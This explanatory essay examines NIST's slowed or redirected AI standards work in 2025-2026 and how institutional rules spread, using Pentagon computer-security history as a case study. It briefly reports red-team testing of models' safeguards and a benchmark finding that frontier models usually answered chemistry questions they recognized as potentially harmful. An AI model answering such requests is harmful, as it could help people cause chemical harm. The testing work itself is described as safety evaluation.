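# Whose AI rules become the US default when the civilian standards body stalls

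## What does NIST do for AI, and in what sense has it stalled?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is an agency of the US Commerce Department that works on measurement, technical standards and guidance. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks and, according to The National, many people credit it with setting American standards for data encryption, cellular networks and the internet. NIST is not a regulator. It does not license AI products or fine the firms that make them, and a company breaks no law by ignoring its AI guidance.

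NIST's guidance gains force when other institutions cite it. A legislature can shield companies from some liability if they followed a NIST framework. A federal agency or a private customer can require a supplier to follow the same framework by writing it into a contract. Auditors need something to audit against, and a NIST document is free, public and often familiar to the people they audit. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing computer security risk, is the usual precedent.

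All of this depends on NIST producing text that others can cite. Since 2025, its AI testing center has lost staff and two directors, and the White House has given NIST new AI priorities. But NIST has published a good deal on AI in 2026, so the claim that it has stalled needs checking.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's main text on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which Congress called for in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after 18 months of work with contributions from more than 240 organizations in industry, universities, civil society and government. Many of the firms that might use the framework therefore had a chance to argue over its wording before its release.

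The first part of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) covers how to think about AI risk and lists the qualities that make a system trustworthy, such as reliability, safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness. The second part, the "Core", sets out four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern applies to the whole organization at every stage, while the other three apply to a particular AI system at specific points in its life.

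Suppose a company that runs clinics wants to buy an AI tool to sort patients' messages by urgency. Under the *govern* function, the company makes an executive responsible for the tool and writes down who may approve it and who may switch it off. To *map* the risks, its staff describe what the tool is for and whom it affects, and list what could go wrong, such as ranking a message about chest pain as routine or doing worse on messages in Spanish. To *measure* the risks, they run the tool on 2,000 old messages that nurses have already sorted and count the urgent ones it misses in each language. To *manage* what they find, they might have a nurse read every message the tool ranks low, repeat the test each quarter, and set a miss rate at which they will withdraw the tool.

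The company chooses that miss rate itself. NIST sets no pass mark, does not inspect the clinics and issues no certificate. Two companies could both follow the AI RMF and reach opposite decisions about the same tool. This makes the framework easy to adopt in any industry, but a contract that requires a supplier to follow it only obliges the supplier to have a process and keep records of it. The customer has to use other contract terms to set how safe the product must be.

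NIST supplements the framework with "profiles" that adapt it to a technology or an industry. It published one for generative AI on July 26, 2024. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, according to the overview page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*.

The framework itself has not changed since 2023. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 recommended federal actions, over 25 of which name NIST. One of them was to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", which on its face only requires deleting text. In a presentation of March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead". No revised text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the plan.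 The framework's website carries a notice that "a revised version is in progress".

### The testing center: CAISI, now CAISSI

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory maintains the AI RMF. A separate, much smaller unit tests AI models. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) presented to its staff and advisers as a transformation of the institute. In the fall of 2026 the unit became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

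The center has relied on cooperation under all three names. Its duties now include making voluntary agreements with AI developers and leading unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for security flaws, helps write guidelines, and argues abroad against what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

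According to the March 2026 presentation, a developer that signs a memorandum of understanding gives the center privileged access to its models before and after release. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers may try to break the models' safeguards. The two sides share results in confidence, which lets the developer fix weaknesses before attackers learn of them. In May 2026 the center added three large developers (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*). The center also chairs a task force on national security testing whose members include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Security Agency.

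The center also works through research agreements with outside evaluators, and one agreement has produced a public result. In February 2025 the center agreed to work with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, and their first benchmark, DualChem, came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model got about 67 percent right. When a model recognized that a question had a possible harmful use, it usually answered anyway.

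The center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official called Fall's appointment interim from the outset and that officials expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the post was still empty, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

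Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress the center's findings. Others think closeness to the president might bring it money and attention. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the center, so the claim rests on the two officials' accounts.

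According to the same report, the center stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. The center did, however, publish an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, and on November 24, about two weeks after the Associated Press story, it released a draft guide to one kind of testing. But a guide to measuring models doesn't replace reports on how particular models did, and the public has lost those reports. Because the agreements are confidential, people outside government and the companies are unlikely to see full results for the newest American models.

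### The "Super Intelligence" order

The center's latest name comes from an order that has also changed the titles of federal documents on AI. On September 29, 2026, President Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, as the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but does not change statutes.

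The order's definition of "superintelligence," quoted in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), refers to the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, so the two terms mean the same thing. Researchers and companies normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, but a federal "SI" guideline covers everything that an "AI" guideline covered, including a program that predicts which invoices will go unpaid. The two meanings could still diverge, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That period ended in late November.

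Agencies have followed the order unevenly. The State and Energy Departments use both terms, sometimes on the same page, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". For people who rely on NIST, the trouble is mostly clerical. Its earlier reports had numbers such as "NIST AI 800-2", while the drafts of November 2026 are in the "SP 2400" series. A state law and the federal guideline it cites may now use different names for the same technology. A contract that cites an older NIST report may also refer to a document whose replacement has a different title and number.

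### What NIST published in 2026

Much of the year's work concerns security. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, formerly the Cyber AI Profile, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers protecting a firm's own AI systems, defending against attackers who use AI, and using AI for defense. NIST is also preparing "control overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a limit on which files a program may open. The overlays may matter more than the profile because an auditor can check whether a firm has a given control.

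On November 9 NIST (2026) released draft SP 2400-102, which classifies attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. It concentrates on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software. NIST intends it as a common vocabulary for later standards, so it consists more of definitions that rule-writers can borrow than of rules. The testing center's November 24 draft, SP 2400-801, is NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help that a model gives people beyond what they could manage without it, and it is the quantity that matters when the worry is that a model could help a novice do dangerous chemistry.

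In July, NIST also began the AI Technology Evaluation, a new testing program that grades models using NIST's own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The program is meant to compare how well models perform, which helps buyers more than it helps anyone setting a safety requirement. In August, NIST released a draft guide to using AI for Cybersecurity Framework paperwork (Vance, 2026, *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*).

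| Text | Last reported stage |
|---|---|
| Revised AI RMF | In progress; no text |
| AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note, April 2026 |
| Control overlays for AI | Draft outline, January 2026 |
| Cyber AI (now SI) Profile | Working sessions, spring 2026 |
| AI 800-2, on automated testing of models | Draft; comments closed March 31, 2026 |
| Guide to AI for Cybersecurity Framework analysis | Preliminary draft, August 2026 |
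| SP 2400-102, on attacks and defenses | Initial public draft; comments to December 18, 2026 |
| SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift | Initial public draft; comments to February 22, 2027 |

By March 2026, NIST had finished reports on statistical models for evaluations (AI 800-3) and on monitoring AI systems after release (AI 800-4). These are aids for specialists, but the documents that a contract or law would be more likely to cite are still among the unfinished ones in the table.

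### Four kinds of stall

A standards body can stall in four ways, each of which leaves a different opening for other institutions. It may produce no text, produce text late, produce text that no one with power supports, or turn to a different mission and leave the old one undone.

NIST has published text on AI, but not in a few important areas. It has released no public test results for American frontier models. It also has no standard yet for securing the data centers that hold the most valuable models. The AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for that purpose, led jointly by the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. In March 2026 NIST was still planning a workshop and a study of gaps in existing standards, with a draft to follow. NIST has also set no test result at which a developer should hold back a model, so an institution that wants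 such a threshold will have to write its own.

*Text without authority* has always described NIST accurately. Its AI guidance was voluntary under Biden too, so the lack of legal force alone is not a stall. Whether NIST has stalled depends more on whether the government backs it, and in 2026 that backing mostly went elsewhere. Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only a consulting role in its provisions on frontier model testing. In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

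The evidence for a *change of mission* is strong, though the change is smaller than the new names suggest. The testing center dropped "safety" from its title in June 2025. The consortium of companies and researchers that advises NIST on AI did the same in May 2026, and took on innovation and adoption as goals. In the March presentation, the first focus area listed for the center was support for the "diffusion and adoption of AI throughout the U.S. economy". NIST has also funded adoption, committing $20 million, twice the testing center's annual budget, to two centers that promote AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. It runs them with the nonprofit MITRE, and in August 2026 it tied both to the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to science and technology.

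However, the list of duties that SSTI reproduced when CAISI got its name in 2025 is close to the late 2026 list, so the second renaming seems to have changed little. Work on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology continued throughout. Social subjects lost their place, with misinformation and diversity on the list of deletions from the AI RMF. Firms and states that want federal guidance on such harms probably won't get it from NIST soon, though NIST could still plausibly write guidance on security.

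The rest is best described as *late text*. Version 1.0 of the AI RMF appeared two months after ChatGPT and well before companies began giving agents long tasks. The 2024 generative AI profile filled part of that gap, and the drafts on agents and uplift may fill more of it. But the uplift draft is open for comment until late February 2027, and the final version will come some time after that.

Delay is a particular problem for NIST because its influence depends on others citing its documents. A lawyer who writes "AI RMF 1.0" into a contract today ties the client to a version that NIST has promised to replace. If the lawyer writes "the current AI RMF" instead, the client accepts terms that nobody outside the government may have seen. The risk is modest if the revision only removes the three topics named in the Action Plan, because the framework's four functions would remain. The risk is larger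 for anyone who needs a rule on AI agents now, such as a Pentagon contracting officer or a state legislator, who can borrow definitions from NIST's drafts but has to write the requirement without its help.

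## How does one institution's rule become the default for everyone?

A rule on AI agents in a government contract binds only the companies that sign the contract, and a state law binds only those that do business in the state. Such a rule sometimes becomes a *de facto default*, meaning that firms follow it and contracts, auditors and courts refer to it, although no law imposes it on all of them. Scholars call the spread of a rule from the firms it binds to those it does not *diffusion*. It can happen through contracts, official supervision, access to a large market, the courts, questionnaires and imitation.

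### Contracts and examiners

When a government agency writes a rule into its contract with a large company, it may include a *flow-down* clause, which requires the company to put the same rule into its contracts with suppliers, who must then put it into contracts with their own. Three levels down, a software firm with 40 employees may have to follow the rule even though it has no contract with the government. It complies because its customer would otherwise be in breach and would look for another supplier.

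A flow-down clause usually covers only the government work. If the software firm also sells the product to hospitals and shops, it can give them the version it built for the government or maintain a separate one. The Pentagon's cybersecurity program for contractors, CMMC, is a large test of which option firms choose.

Bank regulators can influence banks without a contract. Their examiners read a bank's files and question its staff, often using guidance that lacks the force of law. A bank that ignores the guidance can expect written criticism and a follow-up visit. It also needs the same regulators' approval for mergers and other plans, so few banks treat the guidance as optional.

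SR 11-7, the bank guidance on model risk, could spread beyond banking through the companies that sell software to banks. Suppose an examiner asks how a bank knows that a credit model it bought works. The bank asks the vendor, which tests the model and writes up the results. The vendor can then give the same document to an insurer or a retailer at almost no extra cost, and those customers may begin to expect it.

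### Access to a large market

The political scientist David Vogel coined the term "California effect" for the tendency of California's strict rules to spread to other places. His main example in an NPR interview by Ma and Woods (2022) was car emissions, though he also mentioned appliance efficiency and the labeling of hazardous materials. A carmaker has to meet California's emissions limits to sell cars there. Once it has designed a car that does, building that car for every state may cost less than running a second production line.

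The car example, the best-known case of a market spreading a rule, also depended on Congress letting one state write the rule and on other legislatures copying it. In 1967 Congress *preempted*, or displaced, state emission standards for new vehicles, but California's delegation won an exception, according to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. The National Academies' *Light-Duty-Vehicle Emissions Standards* describes how other states later adopted California's 1990 low-emission-vehicle program.

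Firms can help spread a strict foreign rule. A company that already meets it has a reason to lobby for it at home, where it would burden competitors that don't export. In the 1980s German carmakers were selling to the United States, which had stricter emission limits than Europe, and this strengthened Germany's support for tighter European limits. Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, looked for the same pattern in developing countries and found that those exporting more cars and parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves.

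Other tests have been less favorable. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the cost of reducing pollution in each state from 1977 to 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". A likely reason is that those costs cover much more than cars. A factory in Ohio can sell its goods to Californians however much it pollutes, so California's limits on factories give it no reason to pollute less.

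Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, extended Vogel's idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). A shorter version, Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), gives five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rule can govern business elsewhere:

- The jurisdiction has a large market. American carmakers largely ignored an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals because they sold almost no cars there, while Japanese and Korean makers adjusted.
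- It has regulatory capacity, meaning expert staff and the power to punish firms or shut them out.
- It prefers strict rules, since a firm that meets the strictest rule can usually sell under the laxer ones too.
- It regulates something that cannot easily leave. Shoppers stay in Europe when a product rule tightens, but traders could move their business abroad to escape a tax on financial transactions.
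- The firm's product or conduct is *non-divisible*: the firm cannot keep different standards in different markets, or would lose money by doing so.

Cost, law or technology can keep a company from following different rules in different markets. Dow Chemical announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals regulation, because making separate products for separate markets cost too much. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, American approval made no difference, since two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Bradford wrote that Google had to change its practices worldwide because it could not easily isolate the data it collected in Europe. By contrast, European labor rules stay in Europe because a company can easily pay a different minimum wage in each country.

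Later evidence has weakened the privacy example. Frankenreiter, in *Cost-Based California Effects*, tracked the privacy policies of almost 700 webpages for two years from November 2017, a period that included the start of the EU's new privacy law. Most American services promised Europeans more protection than Americans instead of offering everyone the European terms, though firms may treat Americans better than their policies promise. Bradford had allowed for this, noting that firms might develop technology to apply different rules in different markets where they could not yet do so.

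Frankenreiter also complained in ProMarket that most claims about California effects rest on "little more than anecdotes", and pointed out that the mechanism can spread bad rules as well as good ones. If treating customers differently is expensive, a censorship rule in one large market could spread the same way as a privacy rule.

### Courts, auditors and insurers

A firm that fears a lawsuit may adopt a rule even if no customer or regulator has asked it to. A *safe harbor* is a law that shields firms from liability if they followed a named standard. It gives the firm's lawyers a further reason to recommend that standard and to keep records that prove the firm followed it. If the firm operates in ten states and only one has a safe harbor, it will probably still keep one set of records for all ten.

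Negligence suits can have a similar effect without any statute. An injured person has to show that the firm failed to take reasonable care, and a published rule gives that person's lawyer a standard to measure the firm against. Suppose a hospital's AI agent deletes patient records. A rule for defense contractors does not bind the hospital, but a patient's lawyer can ask why the hospital did less to control its agent than a contractor would have done with the same software. The judge may find the comparison unfair, but the hospital's own lawyer, advising it a year earlier, would have had to consider the chance that a judge would accept it.

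In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan counted the courts' ideas of negligence and prudence among the forces that shape organizations. An organization that lacks the expected departments and policies is easier to accuse of carelessness, and may pay for that in court and in insurance premiums. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces it.

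Auditors and insurers spread rules through questionnaires. An insurer that wants to price the risk of a cyberattack cannot study every applicant's computers, so it sends each applicant a form. The form's writer often borrows questions from a published standard, because that is quicker than inventing them and easier to defend. A question such as "Do you keep logs of actions taken by AI agents?" may have begun as a clause in a defense contract, but the form also goes to dentists and trucking companies. An applicant that answers no may pay more or lose coverage. Large customers send similar forms to their suppliers.

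### Imitation

Some firms copy a rule because they don't know what else to do. In *The iron cage revisited*, a reprint of their 1983 article, the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described three processes that make organizations in the same field grow alike. They called this *isomorphism*.

*Coercive* isomorphism comes from political influence and the need to appear legitimate. Contract clauses and bank examinations mostly belong here. *Mimetic* isomorphism is imitation under uncertainty. A company that cannot tell whether its AI controls are adequate copies those of a respected competitor, so that it can at least explain its choice if something goes wrong. *Normative* isomorphism comes from the professions. Security managers and auditors take the same courses, earn the same certificates, and carry their habits from job to job. A manager who learned a control at a defense contractor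 may install it at a supermarket chain without thinking about the Pentagon.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity* describes DiMaggio's research on New England performance venues. In the mid-19th century, these venues offered both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare. Over time they standardized their programs and separated popular from elite entertainment.

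Similar rules don't prove that one institution copied another. Boxenbaum notes in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* that many researchers treated isomorphism, or similarity between organizations, as a cause of diffusion, although the original theory treated it as a result. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) observe in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that a country whose AI law resembles Europe's may have copied it, or may have faced the same problem and reached the same answer. To show that a Pentagon rule spread to supermarkets, we would want to find its wording in their contracts or forms, or at least know that they adopted the practice after the rule and had no other reason to.

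### When does a firm extend a rule to all its sales?

When a rule covers only part of a firm's business, the firm first has to decide whether that part is worth keeping. If it stays, it can apply the rule to all its sales or run two versions of its product. Siegmann and Anderljung set out these choices as a decision tree for companies facing the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft. The same reasoning applies to a company that sells partly to the Pentagon or partly in California.

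The firm should extend the rule when doing so costs less than running a second version plus the expected liability of having one. In symbols, it extends the rule if

C + S < D + (p × L)

where C is the yearly cost of applying the rule to the remaining sales, S is the profit it loses because some of those customers leave or buy less, and D is the yearly cost of keeping a second version. The last term is the expected liability: p is the chance in a given year that having two versions leads to a loss, and L is the size of that loss. The firm might put a government customer on the wrong version, for example, or have to explain to a jury why it kept the safer one from everyone else. If customers like the rule and buy more because of it, S is negative.

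In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a company has $100 million in annual sales of an AI office assistant, including $20 million from government contracts. It makes 60 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. New contract rules require the company to log every action the assistant takes and keep the logs for a year, and forbid customers to use the assistant to rank job applicants. Meeting both rules costs far less than the $12 million profit on the government contracts, so the company stays in that market. It then has to decide whether to apply each rule to the other $80 million in sales.

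| Yearly cost (invented figures) | Activity logging | Ban on ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the rule to other customers (C) | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |
| Profit lost on other customers (S) | $0 | $9.0 million |
| **Total if the company extends the rule** | **$0.4 million** | **$9.1 million** |
| Running a second version (D) | $0.9 million | $0.15 million |
| Expected liability (p × L) | $0.2 million | $1.0 million |
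| **Total if it keeps two versions** | **$1.1 million** | **$1.15 million** |

For logging, C is mostly the cost of storage. A second version would be expensive because the company would have to test every release twice, with and without the logging code. The expected liability is $0.2 million, from a 2 percent chance of losing $10 million. The company logs everyone's activity because doing so saves $0.7 million a year compared with maintaining two versions.

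The ban is different because other customers spend $15 million a year on ranking applicants, which brings in $9 million of profit. The company can obey the ban by switching off that one feature in government accounts. Even with a higher expected liability, a 5 percent chance of losing $20 million, keeping two versions leaves it about $8 million a year better off than keeping one. The chance of that loss would have to reach about 45 percent before the company gave up the business. It therefore keeps selling the feature to everyone else, and the ban affects only government accounts.

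The result for logging is less certain than it looks. If the company could turn logging off for a customer with a simple setting, D might fall to $50,000. Two versions would then cost $0.25 million, compared with $0.4 million for one, so the company would log only the government accounts. A lawyer might also object that an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the logs, which adds to C.

Much therefore depends on how late in a product's development the two versions can split, a point Siegmann and Anderljung call the fork. A rule about training data forces an early fork, because the company may have to train a second model. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself allows a late one, because the company only has to add a line of text at the end. Tesla also had a late fork when Europe tightened its rules on driver assistance, so it reduced Autopilot's functions there with a software update and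 left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

Their forecast for the draft AI Act fits the example. They expected its requirements on record-keeping, risk management and cybersecurity to be among the more likely to spread beyond Europe. They thought its prohibitions were generally unlikely to spread, although a prohibition might change opinion abroad about what is acceptable.

### Seven conditions for spread

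The routes and the decision rule together suggest seven conditions that help a rule spread. Several are adapted from Bradford's to fit rule-makers, such as agencies and states, that do not control a whole national market.

1. The rule is hard to confine to one product line. This raises D, the cost of a second version. It is Bradford's non-divisibility, and the privacy evidence suggests that people overestimate how often software has it.
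2. Its author has leverage over suppliers. A company that can walk away from the contract or the state never has to choose between one version and two. Leverage depends on the share of a firm's sales at stake, so the same agency may be able to dictate terms to a small contractor and have to bargain with a large AI developer.
3. Outsiders can check compliance. If nobody can tell whether a firm complies, the chance of a penalty is small and a questionnaire will collect whatever answers the applicants like to give.
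4. The text is public. Some firms have no government sales and no customers in the state concerned, so the decision rule never applies to them. The rule can reach them only through courts, questionnaires, other legislatures or imitation, and those all need words that people can read and copy.
5. Breach is penalized. A large fine or the loss of a contract raises L, and makes a firm more afraid of putting a customer on the wrong version.
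6. Extension is cheap. This covers both C and S. A rule that needs more staff for every new customer is expensive to extend even if nobody objects to it. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation, for which Facebook employed between 15,000 and 35,000 people by one 2021 estimate. Storing logs is cheap by comparison, but paying people to read them would not be.
7. The rule outlasts a change of government. Suppose the company in the example has to spend $2 million once to move all its customers to the logged version. At a saving of $0.7 million a year, it needs almost three years to get the money back. If it expects the next administration to drop the rule in two, it will wait.

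The seventh condition matters less once a firm has paid to rebuild its product. If the rule disappears, the firm may keep the new version, because going back would cost money too. Firms can therefore keep following a rule after its repeal if it lasted long enough to be built into their products, but only if it is cheap to keep following.

A rule does not need all seven. Penalties matter little when a text spreads by imitation, as a free and well-known framework can. But without leverage or a public text, a rule seems unlikely to spread beyond the firms that first accepted it.

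### Paperwork without the practice

The main objection is that the paperwork may spread without the practice. Meyer and Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal structures, such as departments, policies and procedures, because others expect them. These structures may fit the work badly. General rules don't suit every case, and different outsiders expect incompatible things. An organization that enforced every rule would expose the contradictions and get less done. Organizations therefore *decouple* their formal structure from their work, keeping the structure for outsiders and letting staff work as they think best.

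Decoupling changes what an organization measures. In Meyer and Rowan's account, hospitals count the patients they treat and avoid looking at how many they cure. Inspection becomes a formality, often with the inspectors' cooperation. Accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials at face value because checking them properly would take more work and might shake confidence in the organization. People who believe in the official structure may still work hard informally to make things turn out well, so Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as simple fraud.

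Their article offered a theory with illustrations and ended with proposals for studies that might test it. Some of the better evidence since then concerns voluntary environmental codes such as ISO 14001, a standard for managing a firm's environmental effects. Perkins and Neumayer cite many studies in which trade and foreign investment spread these codes from country to country. They also cite a growing body of research finding that the codes typically do little or nothing for the environmental performance of the firms that join. Together, these findings suggest that the number of adopters is a poor measure of a code's success.

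The evidence does not show that every rule decouples from practice. ISO 14001 covers how a firm manages itself but does not limit how much it pollutes. Car emission standards do set a limit, and a government can test whether a car meets it. Meyer and Rowan similarly observed that customers and officials can inspect and reject a car, but that discrediting a high school graduate is much harder. Decoupling should be worst where nobody can readily judge the product, so the third condition, outside checking, affects whether a practice spreads along with its paperwork.

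NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has no pass mark, so a firm can adopt all four functions on paper and leave its product unchanged. Activity logging is easier to check, because an auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the logs exist and go back a year. But the auditor would have to look at past incidents or stage one to find out whether anyone reads the logs, and whether that person can stop an agent that is doing damage.

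## How far did Pentagon cybersecurity rules spread beyond defense contractors?

The Pentagon has made two long attempts to improve computer security through its purchasing. In the 1980s it began grading computer systems and told its offices to buy ones with good grades. Since 2016 its contracts have specified how suppliers must protect sensitive government information on their own networks. Both sets of rules were public and backed by a large customer, so each had a reasonable chance of spreading to firms that sell nothing to the military.

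### The Orange Book

A computer security center at the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in 1983. It was nicknamed the Orange Book for the color of its cover, and the Pentagon reissued it as a department standard in 1985. At the time, many people often shared one computer, and the Pentagon wanted to know which machines it could trust to stop a user cleared for some files from reading the rest.

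NSA's evaluators put each system in one of seven classes.

| Class | Main requirement added |
|---|---|
| D | None; the system did not reach a higher class |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep others out of their files |
| C2 | The system holds each person to account with a log of their actions, and clears memory and disk space before another user gets it |
| B1 | Files and users carry labels such as "Secret", which the system enforces |
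| B2 | The vendor states the security policy formally and searches for hidden ways to leak data |
| B3 | The security core is small enough to analyze and test thoroughly |
| A1 | Same functions as B3, with formal verification of the design |

The biggest change for users came between C2 and B1. In a class C system, the owner of a file decided who could read it, so a colonel could share a secret report with a clerk who wasn't cleared to see it. A class B system compared the report's label with the clerk's clearance and blocked access, even if the colonel wanted to allow it. Above B1, the extra requirements increasingly concerned evidence that the protections worked.

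A national policy of July 1987 gave federal agencies five years to bring shared systems with classified or sensitive information up to class C2. People in the field called it "C2 by '92".

Vendors treated the classes differently. Digital Equipment earned a C2 rating for its VMS operating system, as did IBM for its mainframe system with a security add-on, and Microsoft designed Windows NT to earn one too. These companies put the C2 functions into the product they sold to everyone. A bank also wants separate logins and a record of who opened which file, and maintaining a second version of an operating system is expensive. Under the decision rule, C was low, S was about zero and D was high.

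Class B labels made ordinary office work harder, and few businesses wanted them. Vendors that built them mostly sold them in separate products, such as Sun's Trusted Solaris and Digital's Security Enhanced VMS. Digital also spent most of the 1980s on a system meant for class A1, then canceled it in 1990, before its general release, because too few customers seemed likely to buy it.

It's hard to say how much of C2's success was due to the Pentagon. Shared computers had passwords and file permissions well before 1983, and business customers would have asked for them anyway. The Orange Book probably did more to spread less obvious functions, such as audit logs and memory clearing, and it gave vendors a short label to use in their advertising.

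The rating program itself worked badly. The government evaluated vendors' products for free, but it had few evaluators and they worked slowly. Each rating covered one version of a product on specified hardware. Windows NT 4.0 came out in 1996 but did not get its C2 rating until the end of 1999, a few months before the next version went on sale. The rating for an earlier version, NT 3.5, applied only to a computer without a network connection.

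Meanwhile, agencies were buying cheap personal computers and networking them. The Orange Book was written for a single shared machine, and the most common personal computer software of the 1980s had no real access controls to evaluate. Many offices bought what they needed and ignored the 1992 deadline. The Pentagon was also becoming a smaller part of the computer market, so vendors had less reason to wait years for its approval. In 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the services to buy commercial products where they could and to rely less on military specifications.

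The United States, Canada and several European countries then merged their separate criteria into the Common Criteria, which appeared in 1996 and later became an international standard. The Orange Book had tied each set of functions to a fixed amount of checking. The Common Criteria separate the two, so a buyer can ask for simple functions with thorough checking, or the reverse. Vendors pay private laboratories to do the evaluations. NSA rewrote C2 as a profile under the new system, and Windows 2000 met it in 2002. About 30 countries now recognize Common Criteria certificates, though most demand still comes from governments and a few industries such as smart cards.

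Mandatory controls similar to class B's later reached civilian computers without a purchasing rule requiring them. In 2000 NSA released free code that added a more flexible version of these controls to Linux. Linux's developers adopted the code in 2003, and Google later built it into Android phones.

### NIST's text in Pentagon contracts

The Pentagon's current rules protect *controlled unclassified information* (CUI), which is unclassified government information that a law or policy requires to be safeguarded. The technical drawings for a fighter jet's landing gear might be an example. A machine shop that makes the part needs the drawings, and a foreign intelligence service may find the shop's network easier to enter than the Pentagon's.

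The main contract clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. It requires contractors to report cyber incidents to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovery and to keep the incident data for 90 days. Any cloud provider they use to store defense information covered by the clause must meet a federal security standard. Contractors must also include the clause in subcontracts that involve handling this information.

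The clause takes its security measures from NIST Special Publication 800-171. NIST published it in 2015, after selecting and adapting controls that federal agencies apply to their own systems. It has 110 requirements, including asking for a second proof of identity at login, encrypting CUI on laptops and reviewing logs. *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications*, from the Pentagon information center CSIAC, breaks the requirements down into 320 objectives.

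The Pentagon thus required contractors to follow a standard that NIST had written. With the Orange Book, a defense agency had both written the standard and required its use. The newer arrangement saved the Pentagon from writing its own standard and gave contractors one meant for any organization outside the federal government.

Another problem with the arrangement is that NIST can improve its text without changing what contractors have to do. The clause originally told contractors to follow whichever edition was current when the Pentagon asked for bids. In May 2024, just before NIST released revision 3, the Pentagon changed the clause to hold contractors to revision 2. Almost two years later, it had still not moved its certification program to the new revision, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Once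 it does, updating the training and examinations for assessors could take up to another year.

### Scores and false scores

For several years contractors mostly judged their own compliance. Since late 2020 they have also had to post a score in a Pentagon database. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. For example, a machine shop would score 101 if it lost five points for not requiring a second proof of identity at login, three for using encryption software that lacks federal validation, and one for never rehearsing its response to a break-in.

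A contractor that scores its own compliance has a reason to be generous, since buyers can see the score but will rarely check it. In 2019, the Pentagon's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently apply the cybersecurity requirements. Failures included weak passwords and a lack of multifactor authentication. According to GAO, that audit led the Pentagon to start a certification program.

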